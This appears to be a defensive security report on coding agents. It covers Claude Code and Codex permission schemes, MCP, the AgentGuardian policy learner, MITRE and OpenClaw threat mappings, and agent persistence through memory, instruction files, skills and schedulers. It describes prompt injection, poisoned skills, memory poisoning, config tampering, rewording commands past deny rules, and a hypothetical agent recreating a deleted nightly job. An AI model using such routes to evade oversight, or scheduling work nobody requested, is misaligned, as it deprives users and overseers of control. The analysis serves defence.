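| plan | Blocked until the user approves a plan | Reviewed by the classifier, or by the user if auto mode is unavailable |
| auto | Allowed | Reviewed by the classifier |
| dontAsk | Blocked | Blocked |
| bypassPermissions | Allowed | Allowed |

Since August, Anthropic has extended auto mode from most plans to all of them. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, it is the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Unattended runs now default to Manual mode, and any call that needs approval then fails unless the developer has set up something to approve it.

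In auto mode, Claude Code checks each call in a fixed order. It first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, then approves read-only actions and edits inside the project, with some exceptions. A few of the remaining calls go straight to the user, and the rest go to the classifier. The package download would therefore count as reviewed, although the classifier's default rules permit installing packages the project already lists as requirements.

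The exceptions include protected paths, as in Codex, but Anthropic's list is longer. It covers version-control folders, most of Claude Code's own configuration, and the files a shell runs at startup. An allow rule in a settings file cannot approve edits to these paths in advance. Auto mode sends these edits to the classifier. The bypassPermissions mode lets them through, which is one reason Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

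Claude Code removes tool results from the requests it sends to Anthropic's classifier so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the classifier directly. OpenAI's reviewer does receive relevant tool outputs. These probably help it judge whether an action makes sense, but they also give hostile text a way to reach it.

The user's messages also affect the classifier's decisions. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to push code to a shared server, even though its default rules would permit some of them. Approvals have to be more specific, which is sensible because the classifier has misjudged consent in the past. A message must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that the agent may overwrite.

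A limit that the user states in conversation can be lost, however. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, and Claude Code sometimes shortens long conversations to save space. If that removes the user's message, the classifier no longer applies the limit. Anthropic's documentation recommends writing a deny rule to prevent this.

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Codex ends the turn in the comparable case. If an unattended Claude Code run can't prompt anyone, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

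### Claude Code's rules, hooks and sandbox

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules. The first match decides, however specific the others are. If a user denies a whole family of cloud commands, no allow rule can make an exception for a harmless one. In Codex's permission profiles, by contrast, a more specific file path entry can reopen part of a folder that a broader entry has closed. An administrator who copies a policy from one product to the other could easily get an unintended result.

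Claude Code enforces these rules regardless of what the model tries to do. Instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing guidance for the agent, influence what the model tries but not what Claude Code permits. An instruction in CLAUDE.md not to use the network therefore adds no coverage.

Rules for shell commands match the text of a command, so a deny rule can miss a differently worded command that runs the same program. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold, or a hook for checking the full command.

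A hook is a program supplied by the user that Claude Code runs at a set moment. A PreToolUse hook runs before the permission prompt and can refuse a tool call, force the prompt or skip it. For example, an organisation could use one to check every proposed database command against its list of live databases. A hook's refusal overrides any allow rule, but its approval cannot override a deny rule.

A user-installed mod, a newer kind of add-on, can approve a call that a deny rule forbids if the machine has no managed settings and no login from a Team or Enterprise plan. If either is present, the deny rule holds by default.

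When a user enables the sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network hosts shell commands and the programs they start can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. When a command needs a new network domain, Claude Code asks the user. In auto mode, the agent instead lists the hosts the command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command.

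Turning on the sandbox also changes some calls from reviewed to allowed, because most sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt by default. This can be worthwhile, since people who face constant prompts may stop reading them. But a team that counts only blocked and reviewed calls as covered would see its coverage fall, even though it had added a protection.

If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it again outside the sandbox. That request goes through the normal permission rules, and an allow rule may approve it without prompting the user. A strict mode turns off these retries.

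Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies only to shell commands. Anthropic notes that the file-editing tools, the hooks and the servers that provide outside tools all run directly on the user's machine. The documented remedy is to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

Managed settings override all other settings, including options a user types when starting the program. Administrators can disable auto mode and bypassPermissions, and make Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the organisation's own. They can also limit which outside servers people connect to, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*.

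### What the Model Context Protocol adds

Agents use many outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to other systems. A company with a customer database, for instance, can run an MCP server that presents the database's functions as tools. The agent's software connects to the server as a client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes MCP tools as "model-controlled," meaning that the model normally decides when to call one.

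*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, dated 28 July 2026, as a break with earlier versions. Its largest change was to remove sessions. Clients and servers used to set up a lasting connection through an initial exchange of messages. Now each request carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls issues a reference, which the model passes back as ordinary tool input. In principle, this puts more of what a call depends on into the call itself, where a reviewer or an automated rule can check it.

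MCP bases authorisation on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. The application receives a token that specifies what it may do. Since mid-2025, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, MCP has required each token to be tied to a particular server, which prevents one server from using it at another. The November 2025 version added consent in stages, so that a client can request wider access when a task needs it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 version added a check on which service issued an authorisation response.

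Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application, and may cross several organisations. OAuth helps determine which of these parties may access which data, but not whether a particular call suits the task. A hijacked agent with a valid token looks the same to the server as one doing its job, so the client still needs its own allow rules, permission prompts and reviewers.

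MCP gives the client some help with this through annotations, which are labels that a server attaches to its tools. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy things, whether repeating a call has further effects, and whether it reaches outside its local environment. If a server provides none, the client should assume by default that the tool can change things, destroy them and reach outside systems.

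But the server writes its own labels, so the MCP specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. The maintainers repeat this in a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. By then, people had submitted five separate proposals for new annotations, according to *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026). More labels would let a client make finer distinctions, but would not make a dishonest server more reliable.

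Codex partly guards against wrong tool labels by always requiring approval for a tool labelled destructive, even if another label marks it as read-only. This causes an unnecessary prompt when the destructive label is wrong, but trusting a wrong read-only label could let the agent delete a database without approval. Claude Code users can avoid relying on labels by writing rules for a named server or a single tool. An organisation can also set some connected tools to prompt on every call, and where that setting reaches a session, it applies even in bypassPermissions mode.

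### Learning the rules from an agent's behaviour

All these schemes need someone to decide what an agent should be able to do. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to derive the rules from observation instead. The system records an agent during a staging phase in which people give it only legitimate tasks, then writes a policy for each tool and checks later calls against it.

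A policy has three parts. The first describes acceptable inputs as text patterns, such as file names of a certain form. The second sets limits on measurable features, including the length of the input, the processing time and the hours of the day when the agent normally works. The third is a graph of which tools the agent may call after which others. One research agent, for example, always listed the files in a folder before it read any of them, and read files before it searched the web. A call that breaks this order violates the policy even if its input looks normal. The graph addresses the unsafe chaining described in OWASP's Tool Misuse entry.

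The researchers tested AgentGuardian on two applications, one that researches and summarises topics and one that diagnoses computer faults. For each application, AgentGuardian learned its policies from 60 legitimate tasks in staging and was then tested on 40 other legitimate tasks and ten misleading ones. It caught 18 of the 20 misleading tasks, and both misses were in the computer-support application. It wrongly rejected eight of the 80 legitimate test tasks. Four had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four followed sequences of steps that had not come up in staging.

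Another six of the 80 legitimate tasks (7.5%) failed because the agent's model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. AgentGuardian flagged all six. With a smaller model, 37 of the 80 tasks failed this way. A policy of this kind can therefore catch a model's mistakes as well as attacks, but it can't make an unreliable agent complete its tasks.

Twenty misleading cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of attacks, detecting 18 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%. The researchers also wrote the cases themselves, and real attackers would adapt to the policies.

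The approach depends heavily on the staging phase. With only ten examples, the pattern for a file-writing tool accepted almost any text, while 60 examples produced a much stricter one. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that rare but valid inputs will still fall outside what the system has learned, and that text patterns cannot reliably separate harmless instructions from hostile ones when a tool accepts free text. They also assume that nothing goes wrong during staging, and suggest that IT staff review unusual inputs before the system learns from them. Without that review, an agent that set up unrequested nightly jobs during staging could end up with a policy that permits them.

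AgentGuardian responds to a violation by raising an alert and telling the agent's model to interrupt the work. In critical cases, it can also shut the agent down. Only a response that stops the call counts as blocking, since an alert by itself is a form of logging.

The method probably works better for agents that repeat similar work, like the two in the test, than for coding agents, whose tasks and tool sequences change from day to day.

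## Matching a tool list to the tactics

AgentGuardian derives its rules by watching an agent work. The alternative is to go through the agent's tools before it starts and work out which tactics each one could serve. MITRE and OpenClaw's own maintainers both mapped OpenClaw this way in February 2026, within a week of each other, and their results differ more than one might expect.

### From a list of tools to a list of risks

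The steps below follow the structure of OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which covers, in order, the parts of the system, the boundaries between them, the threats, the controls and the priorities. The example is the agent repairing the sales report.

1. List the tools and the credentials behind them. The agent has a shell, a file editor and a scheduler. The shell runs under the programmer's account, and the report program's settings contain a password for the sales database. The password belongs on the list because the agent can use whatever its tools can read.
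2. Mark the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or control passes between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. One lies between the agent and the web pages it reads, and another between the agent and the live database.
3. Match each affordance to catalogue entries. The scheduler matches ATT&CK's Scheduled Task/Job, and so does the shell.
4. Record the existing control for each match: whether the permission scheme blocks the call, sends it for review or allows it, and what the sandbox would still prevent.
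5. Rank what remains, usually by how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

The second step matters because a tool list shows what an agent can do but not who can influence it. OpenClaw's maintainers mark five boundaries. Messages from chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram cross the first. The others separate one user's session from another's, and the agent from the machine its tools run on, from web pages and emails, and from extensions written by strangers. The maintainers also list six data flows and the protection on each, such as filters on the agent's replies.

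Matching takes the most judgement. According to *ThreatForest* (2026), diagramming programs such as OWASP Threat Dragon can suggest standard threats wherever data crosses a trust boundary, but do not link them to a catalogue of techniques. To fill this gap, the ThreatForest system uses AI agents to draft attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a goal, and then searches a catalogue for the closest entries. Without such a system, a person has to make each match, and competent people can disagree.

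### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

OpenClaw gives a model access to a user's messaging services, files and shell. MITRE (2026) examined four cases reported between 25 January and 3 February: control interfaces exposed to the internet, a poisoned extension, a malicious link, and a web page with hidden instructions. MITRE mapped the cases to ATLAS and reported seven new techniques.

The investigation's main product is a table of 14 techniques under nine tactics. For each technique, MITRE lists the OpenClaw weakness that makes it possible, the technique's maturity and the ATLAS mitigations that apply. In the entry on harvesting credentials through an agent's tools, for example, the weakness is that a single agent can reach the whole file system, the stored credentials and the network, with no approval step in between. The mitigations are three kinds of limits on agent and tool permissions.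 The table also includes older techniques, such as AI Agent Context Poisoning.

MITRE listed mitigations for 11 of the 14 techniques (79%). The other three, which it marked "Still Under Investigation", were following a malicious link, escaping from a container to the host machine, and modifying an agent's configuration. The escape was the only technique under Privilege Escalation, and the configuration change was the only one under Defense Evasion, so two of the nine tactics had no mitigation. MITRE also named configuration changes among the most common techniques in its investigations. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend checking the integrity of configuration files and logging changes to them.

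The mitigations in this table are recommendations, not evidence that OpenClaw had those controls. Some, such as logging for context poisoning, would not count as coverage even if OpenClaw adopted them. MITRE recommends human approval for only three of the 14 techniques: collecting data from AI services, sending data out through the agent's tools, and destroying data with those tools.

Those three tactics share a weakness. OpenClaw did not require approval for destructive operations, credential use or sending data outside, even when old and untrusted memories had influenced the agent's decision. One approval rule for such operations would therefore help with all three. Finding shared weaknesses is probably the most practical benefit of writing a mapping out in full, since a weakness that appears in several rows is a good place to add a control.

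To decide what matters most, MITRE combined the four cases into a single graph of attack paths and looked for recurring techniques, which Sundar calls "chokepoint techniques". The most common included prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and configuration changes. MITRE also used each technique's maturity as a proxy for how likely it is in practice.

Neither measure is strong here. There are only four cases, and security researchers found or demonstrated all of them, so the recurring techniques may partly reflect what researchers tend to look for. The maturity labels draw on wider evidence. MITRE gave exfiltration through an agent's tools its highest label, Realized.

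### OpenClaw's own threat model

The maintainers began their work before MITRE published. An early version, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), is dated 4 February and gives its method as ATLAS combined with data flow diagrams. The current version, still a draft, lists 22 threats, each with its matching ATLAS technique, affected components, current mitigations, remaining risk and recommended changes.

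The entry on malicious skills in OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* is an example. Skills are extensions that users download from the ClawHub marketplace. The current mitigations are a minimum age for publishers' accounts, two kinds of automated scan and a review by an AI model. The maintainers still rate the remaining risk as high because an installed skill runs with the agent's privileges and without a sandbox. They recommend sandboxing skills and expanding community review.

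They are similarly frank about how much individual controls help, which a bare list would not show. They rate the check on file paths as highly effective, but assign a low security value to the rule that every skill must include a description file, because the file is "informational only".

The maintainers rank 13 of the 22 threats by likelihood and impact. Six of them show how the ranking works.

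| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk level | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | High | Critical | Critical | P0 |
| Malicious skill | High | Critical | Critical | P0 |
| Credential theft | Medium | Critical | Critical | P0 |
| Unauthorised commands | Medium | Critical | High | P1 |
| Excessive use by one sender | High | Medium | High | P1 |
| Evading marketplace moderation | High | Medium | Medium | P2 |

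Only the first three threats have the top priority, P0. Another team could not reproduce the ranking from the likelihood and impact scores alone, because credential theft and unauthorised commands have the same scores but different risk levels, as do the last two threats. There may be good reasons for these differences. For instance, stolen credentials can give access to many other services.

The ranking leaves out the other nine threats. One of these is tampering with the agent's configuration. The maintainers rate its remaining risk as medium because it "requires local access". That looks optimistic, since in one of MITRE's cases a researcher changed the configuration through a malicious link. The maintainers' medium-term recommendations do include integrity checks for the configuration.

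The two mappings also disagree about which threats belong under which tactic. MITRE lists only one technique under Persistence, context poisoning, which includes planting false memories. The maintainers list three threats under Persistence, malicious skills, poisoned skill updates and configuration tampering, none of which concerns memory. They map malicious skills to the compromised AI software technique, which MITRE puts under Initial Access, the tactic of getting into a system.

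MITRE and the maintainers also classify a change to the agent's configuration differently. MITRE treats it as Defense Evasion and uses the ATLAS technique Modify AI Agent Configuration. The maintainers treat it as Persistence and match it to a supply-chain technique about compromised data. Both tactics are reasonable, because a configuration change can switch off a safeguard and also last into the next session. The maintainers' choice of technique is harder to defend, since ATLAS already had one for this action. They match their 22 threats to only nine techniques, so a count of techniques would make their analysis look narrower than it is.

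Differences also arise from scope. OpenClaw's policy on vulnerability reports excludes exposure to the public internet and prompt injection that does not get past a boundary. MITRE's first case began with hundreds of control interfaces exposed to the public internet. A software maker can reasonably decline to treat a user's network settings as a flaw in its product, but the organisation running the agent still has to deal with them.

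### A worked example from Claude Code

Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists the tools built into Claude Code and whether each one requires permission. These permission requirements apply to Manual mode and to files inside the project folder. The table below matches six of the tools to ATT&CK tactics. The matches are illustrative, are based on the tools' descriptions, and do not come from Anthropic. Two of the tactics have not come up yet. Discovery means learning about a system, and Collection means gathering data that may be worth taking.

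| Tool | What it does | Tactics it could serve | Permission required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | Runs shell commands | Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Impairment, Discovery, Collection, Exfiltration | Yes |
| Edit | Changes files | Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Impairment | Yes |
| WebFetch | Fetches a web page | Exfiltration | Yes |
| Read | Reads files | Discovery, Collection | No |
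| CronCreate | Schedules a prompt within the session | Persistence | No |
| Agent | Starts a subagent | Those of the subagent's own tools | No |

Some of these matches are less obvious. WebFetch appears under Exfiltration because a request for a page also sends information to the site. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend limiting their similar tool to approved addresses for this reason. CronCreate is a weak case of Persistence because its tasks belong to one session, although Claude Code restores any unexpired ones when the user resumes that session. It also schedules a prompt for the model, so the agent would still have to call other tools to act on it.

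A subagent is a second agent that does part of the work and returns a result to the first. Starting one does not prompt the user, but according to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the subagent's own tool calls against the permission rules. The "No" in the table therefore does not mean that an agent can avoid the rules by delegating. If a subagent working in the background needs approval, the prompt appears in the user's main session with the subagent's name. By default, a subagent inherits every tool available to subagents. Anthropic suggests limiting this with a shorter tool list, for example one without the shell, or with deny rules.

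How much of this table is covered depends on what one counts. Three of the six tools (50%) require permission, and those three account for 11 of the table's 14 pairs of a tool and a tactic. One could also count a tactic as covered if at least one of its tools requires permission, or only if all of them do. The results below leave out the Agent tool except in the first row, since it has no tactics of its own. The last column gives the figures if the user allows all shell commands in advance.

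| What is counted | Normal Manual mode | All shell commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that require permission | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Tool and tactic pairs that require permission | 11 of 14 (79%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Tactics with at least one tool that requires permission | 7 of 7 (100%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Tactics whose tools all require permission | 4 of 7 (57%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |

The same settings can therefore score anything from 50% to 100%. The strictest count of tactics is the most useful for security, because an agent or an attacker needs only one unguarded route. It also best shows the importance of the shell. Allowing all shell commands lowers the count of tools by 17 percentage points, because it changes the setting for one tool, but it lowers the strictest count of tactics to zero, because the shell can be used for all seven.

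Even these figures simplify the settings. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only shell commands without asking for permission. If the shell's matches with Discovery and Collection therefore count as unguarded, the figure in the third row falls from 100% to 71% and the one in the second row from 79% to 64%. But Claude Code does ask before reading a file outside the project, although the table has "No" for Read.

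The result also depends on the permission mode. Auto mode treats protected paths differently from other project files, and those paths matter most for Persistence and Defense Impairment. A single "Yes" or "No" for the Edit tool would be inaccurate in that mode, so a careful mapping needs a separate row for protected files.

### Starting from what the system may do

While ATT&CK and ATLAS start from what attackers do, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research start from what an operator lets an AI system do. They study loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Ideally, they would base precautions on what a system is capable of and inclined to do, but researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, or at what level they become dangerous.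 Their framework therefore focuses on three things people can decide from outside the model.

Deployment context is a use case and the environment in which it takes place. An AI system that transliterates archive documents for a military carries much less risk than one that helps the same military choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and if complexity or lack of time could let the malfunction spread from one system to another. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military use, and AI research and development. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

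Stix and colleagues define affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that a system has. For instance, access to email infrastructure lets a system contact people, and the ability to create cloud accounts could let it give itself more computing resources or wider privileges. They recommend asking whether the task needs each affordance and, if it does, considering every action the affordance could enable and limiting the harmful ones through permissions.

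Permissions are the actions a system is authorised to take. A system might have access to a social media site to read posts, but no permission to publish any. Under the long-standing security principle of least privilege, operators should grant only the permissions a task requires. Stix and colleagues add that wider permissions usually mean less human oversight, a loss that operators should weigh against the convenience. They also warn that advanced systems might one day manipulate users into granting more affordances or permissions.

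This approach leads to some different decisions about the agent repairing the sales report. The agent needs to read sales figures but not change them, so the operator could give it a read-only database account. It may need to restore one nightly job, but it does not need permission to create others. A catalogue mapping could find the same problems, but it normally starts with the tools the agent already has and identifies what could go wrong with them. The Apollo framework starts with whether the agent needs a tool at all, and so may remove it.

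The framework also accounts for the stakes, whereas ATT&CK classifies a scheduled job as the same technique on a test machine as on a hospital's main server. Because the framework doesn't require an adversary or a precedent, it can also cover an overeager agent or an action that no catalogue lists.

The framework's main weakness is that considering "every action" an affordance could enable is very open-ended. Someone reviewing a file editor might think of damaged documents but forget startup files or saved memories. A catalogue lists many things that people have already thought of, often with evidence and mitigations. The framework is also less useful for hijacked agents, because Stix and colleagues leave the specific ways misuse could cause a malfunction outside their scope.

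The aims differ in scale too. Stix and colleagues developed the framework for events that cause great damage and are hard to contain. They put smaller, more easily contained failures in a separate category, Deviation, which they set aside. An unrequested nightly job would normally fall into that category. Their questions still work for such cases, but their examples and priorities come from much larger events.

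An operator can combine the two approaches by first removing the tools and permissions that the task does not need, then checking the rest against the catalogues. In comments to NIST, Apollo Research recommended more work on the affordances and permissions that agents could receive in high-stakes settings, so that people can design better threat models.

Stix and colleagues expect their approach to become harder to maintain as models improve, because limits make a system less useful and operators will face growing economic and strategic pressure to loosen them. They recommend reassessing the limits at set intervals and whenever the risks change. A tool mapping needs the same reassessment, since a single new connector or standing approval can put it out of date.

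### The limits of coverage scores

Security teams often present ATT&CK coverage as a heatmap, a grid of techniques with the covered ones in green. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, points out that two organisations can both show a technique in green while differing greatly in how well they detect it. One may have a single rule that catches one version of the technique, while the other may catch nearly every version.

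To measure the difference, Feffer and her colleagues at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense divide each technique into implementations, which are ways of carrying it out that differ in their steps and the parts of the system they touch. Creating a scheduled task on Windows, for example, is one technique that a person can carry out with a command-line utility, with a scripting language, or by changing the system's settings database directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and the available rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2 out of 8, but it would still be green on the heatmap.

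Feffer also separates the number of implementations a rule detects from the quality of the detection. Quality consists of robustness, which is how hard the rule is for an attacker to avoid, and precision, which is how well it distinguishes malicious activity from normal work. The two can conflict. For example, a rule that looks for one particular file name may be very precise but useless once the attacker renames the file.

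The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 detection rules that use Windows security logs and found that their links to ATT&CK techniques did not show how deep or how good the coverage was. A follow-up, *Windows Security Case Study Part 2*, applied the method to the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon and found that high coverage of techniques could hide gaps in the coverage of their implementations.

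This research concerns rules that detect an action in a log, while a permission scheme decides whether the action takes place, but both can miss other ways of performing the same action. A Claude Code deny rule for one shell command covers only one implementation. The sandbox is more robust because its limits do not depend on how the agent words the command. Permission schemes can also produce the equivalent of false alarms, as when AgentGuardian wrongly rejects legitimate tasks. Too many of these rejections would encourage users to switch the checks off.

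The problem is worst for the shell. ATT&CK's technique for running commands and scripts, Command and Scripting Interpreter, includes an enormous range of ordinary work. Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean* (2026) calls a claim to cover it "virtually meaningless" unless the claimant defines coverage. For a coding agent, a useful definition would list the commands that run without review, those that need review, and the files and network hosts that any of them can reach.

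A high score can mislead even if every control behind it works, because some techniques matter more than others. In the study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues gave each account holder a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The correlation between account holders' risk scores and the breadth of techniques they used was only 0.27, so breadth accounts for about 7% of the variation in the risk scores. The median account holder used 16 techniques, and several rated low-risk used more than 30.

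The kind of activity was more informative. Only 54 account holders used a model for Lateral Movement, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Defense Evasion was far more common, and the highest-risk and lowest-risk account holders used it at about the same rate. The scores are Anthropic's measure of how concerning each case was, and they do not predict whether an attack would succeed. The exact figures would not apply to an agent doing office work, but they are a good reason to weight the tactics in a mapping by likely harm. A simple percentage gives a control on Lateral Movement no more weight than a control on Defense Evasion.

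## Persistence through memory, instruction files and scheduled tasks

Starting a new session clears an agent's context, the text its model reads before each decision, but not what the agent saved elsewhere. According to Anthropic, every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window. But Claude Code loads standing instructions from files and notes from earlier sessions at the start of each conversation. Anyone who can change those files can therefore influence what the agent does next.

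Suppose the agent that repaired the sales report also scheduled a nightly check that nobody asked for, and saved a note that the user wants the report checked every night. The user finds the check and deletes it. A week later, in a new session, the agent reads the note, sees no nightly check and creates another. This counts as persistence because the agent's influence survived an attempt to remove it, even though there was no attacker and the agent wasn't protecting a goal of its own. The user needed to delete the note as well as the check.

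### Long-term memory

Claude Code's long-term memory, called auto memory, consists of notes the agent writes for itself so that the user doesn't have to keep explaining the same things. Anthropic lists four kinds: the user's role and preferences, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing work and deadlines, and where to find information outside the project. The agent records what it expects to be useful later and leaves out anything it can work out from the code.

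Claude Code keeps its notes in plain text files on the user's machine, with one folder per project. At the start of every conversation, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the longer notes when it needs them. Most subagents don't receive the main conversation's notes, which limits how far a bad note can spread.

The matching MITRE ATLAS entry is *Memory*, a sub-technique of AI Agent Context Poisoning. According to the entry, the problem arises because ordinary conversation controls what a model remembers. A user can ask the model to remember a preference, and an attacker can make the same kind of request with text planted in a web page. The resulting memory may contain an instruction to leak private conversations, or it may steer the user towards whatever the attacker is promoting.

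In its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE found that "all memory is undifferentiated by source". OpenClaw stored text from web pages, the user's commands and the output of third-party skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. If a later session retrieves a note that a certain supplier is reliable, nothing in the note shows whether it came from the user or the supplier's website. MITRE also noted that a single agent read untrusted material and carried out high-privilege actions, with access to the same memory for both. Its recommendations include hardening the memory and separating the agent's components.

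Claude Code labels each note with its type and when it was written. The time helps identify stale notes, but neither label shows which page or message prompted the note. Claude Code also deletes old session transcripts after a set period, while notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. A note can therefore outlast the transcript of the steps that led to it, which are usually the best clue to why an agent did something.

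There is some evidence that people attempt memory poisoning outside laboratories. Automation Switch's guide to the subject quotes a report from 10 February 2026 in which Microsoft counted 50 distinct attempts over 60 days to influence AI assistants' memory for promotional purposes, by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The attempts used links, prompts hidden in other content, or prompts that users pasted in themselves. The figures don't show how many attempts succeeded, and the products involved, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, are mainly assistants rather than coding agents. But the companies apparently wanted the assistants to recommend them, so marketers as well as intruders may be poisoning memories.

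MITRE had graded context poisoning as Demonstrated a day earlier. Microsoft's cases arguably qualify as Realized, since the attempts came from real companies rather than researchers.

Auto memory is on by default in local sessions and off by default in most self-hosted ones. Users can browse, edit and delete the notes through a memory menu, and can turn the feature off entirely or for one project. Claude Code shows a short message when the agent saves or recalls a note. Saving a memory counts as allowed because the user doesn't have to approve it.

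### Instruction files

A CLAUDE.md file contains people's guidance for Claude Code, such as how to build the project and which conventions to follow. Claude Code loads the one in the current folder and any in the folders above it. If there is none, recent versions normally read AGENTS.md instead, a similar file that other coding agents use. One AGENTS.md file can therefore influence agents from several companies.

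Instruction files can also spread further than memories. Auto memory stays on one machine, whereas a project's CLAUDE.md is usually shared with everyone who works on the code. An unwanted line can reach a colleague's agent the next time that colleague updates their copy. But version control shows who changed the line and gives the team a chance to review it, which it cannot do for a user's auto memory.

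Instruction files also persist within a session. When Claude Code shortens a long conversation, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but an instruction that the user gave only in conversation may disappear. A bad line in the file can therefore outlast the user's correction in conversation, so the user needs to correct the file itself.

MITRE ATLAS has no entry specifically for instruction files. The closest is the parent technique *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which is broad enough to include them. An edit to an instruction file that also loosens the agent's security settings would fall under *Modify AI Agent Configuration*.

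Anthropic explains that instructions in CLAUDE.md don't change the permission rules, so those rules also limit the damage from a planted line. If a planted line led the agent to create a scheduled job through the shell, the command would still go through the usual review. The rules provide much less protection against actions they already allow.

Claude Code has one approval step for loading instructions. A project's CLAUDE.md can import text from other files. The first time an import points outside the working folder, Claude Code lists the files and asks the user to approve them. Anthropic says this protects users from files that other people commit to a shared project. Users can also log which instruction files load, when and why. A separate audit checks for outdated or conflicting instructions and proposes edits. Anthropic describes it as a way to find mistakes, so it may well miss a planted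 instruction that is clear, current and consistent with the rest.

In the fourth of MITRE's OpenClaw cases, AML.CS0051, researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, showed that a malicious web page could make the agent run a tool without approval. This added the attacker's instructions to future system prompts, the standing text that a model receives before the user's request. The attacker could then send the agent new commands from a remote server. Clearing the context would not have removed the instructions, because OpenClaw would have loaded them again each time. For indirect prompt injection, MITRE recommends guardrails on the model and restrictions on tool use when untrusted data is involved.

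### Installed skills

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent uses for a particular kind of task. In Claude Code, a skill loads only when the user invokes it or the model judges it relevant, so it has fewer chances to influence the agent than a CLAUDE.md file, which loads every time. Anthropic lists the tool that runs skills as needing permission in Manual mode.

MITRE found that OpenClaw's skills can write directly to the agent's persistent memory. Uninstalling a bad skill would therefore not necessarily remove the memories it wrote.

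In MITRE's second OpenClaw case, AML.CS0049, researchers demonstrated an attack by publishing a poisoned skill on the marketplace. The skill could run arbitrary code on a user's system, which an attacker could have used to steal credentials or data. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, which MITRE links to flaws in the marketplace's interface that created a false sense of trust. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a skill is safe. MITRE lists limiting the permissions of the agent's tools as the mitigation for compromised AI software.

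Skills can also become dangerous after installation. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes a related form of persistence, in which an adversary tampers with a harmless tool the agent already uses. OpenClaw's maintainers list a similar threat for skills, where an attacker takes over a popular skill and publishes a malicious update. The marketplace scans new versions, but the maintainers rate the remaining risk as high because automatic updates may install a bad version before the review finishes. The recommended remedies are signed updates, rollback, and version pinning, which keeps an agent on a version the user has chosen. The maintainers give this threat only third-level priority because they consider it unlikely.

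According to OpenClaw, sufficiently novel disguises can also get past the marketplace's pattern-based checks, and two other checks work only if the operator enables them. The sandbox that the maintainers recommend for skills would help even if every scan missed the problem.

VirusTotal (2026), a service that scans files for malware, reported a published skill that also used scheduling. It had the agent contact an outside server every four hours to receive instructions, upload data and check for updates. The agent's own scheduler triggered these contacts, so no separate program had to keep running on the machine. VirusTotal thought the skill looked like an art project or a social experiment, but called the mechanism dangerous, partly because it made the agent prioritize spreading the skill over its main work.

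### Scheduled tasks within a session

ATT&CK covers all scheduled work under Scheduled Task/Job, which was written with operating systems in mind. Agent products now have their own schedulers, which usually store a prompt for the model instead of a program to run. A prompt is harder to assess in advance because the agent decides how to carry it out when the task runs.

Claude Code's session scheduler is for short-term work, such as checking every few minutes whether a build has finished. In Manual mode, the agent can create a scheduled task without asking for permission. The task's prompt runs in the same session, between the user's turns, so the agent has the same tools and faces the same permission checks.

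Anthropic limits scheduled tasks in several ways. A session can hold at most 50 tasks, and they stop when the session exits. A recurring task runs one last time after seven days, then deletes itself. Users can ask the agent to list or cancel tasks, or turn the scheduler off with an environment variable.

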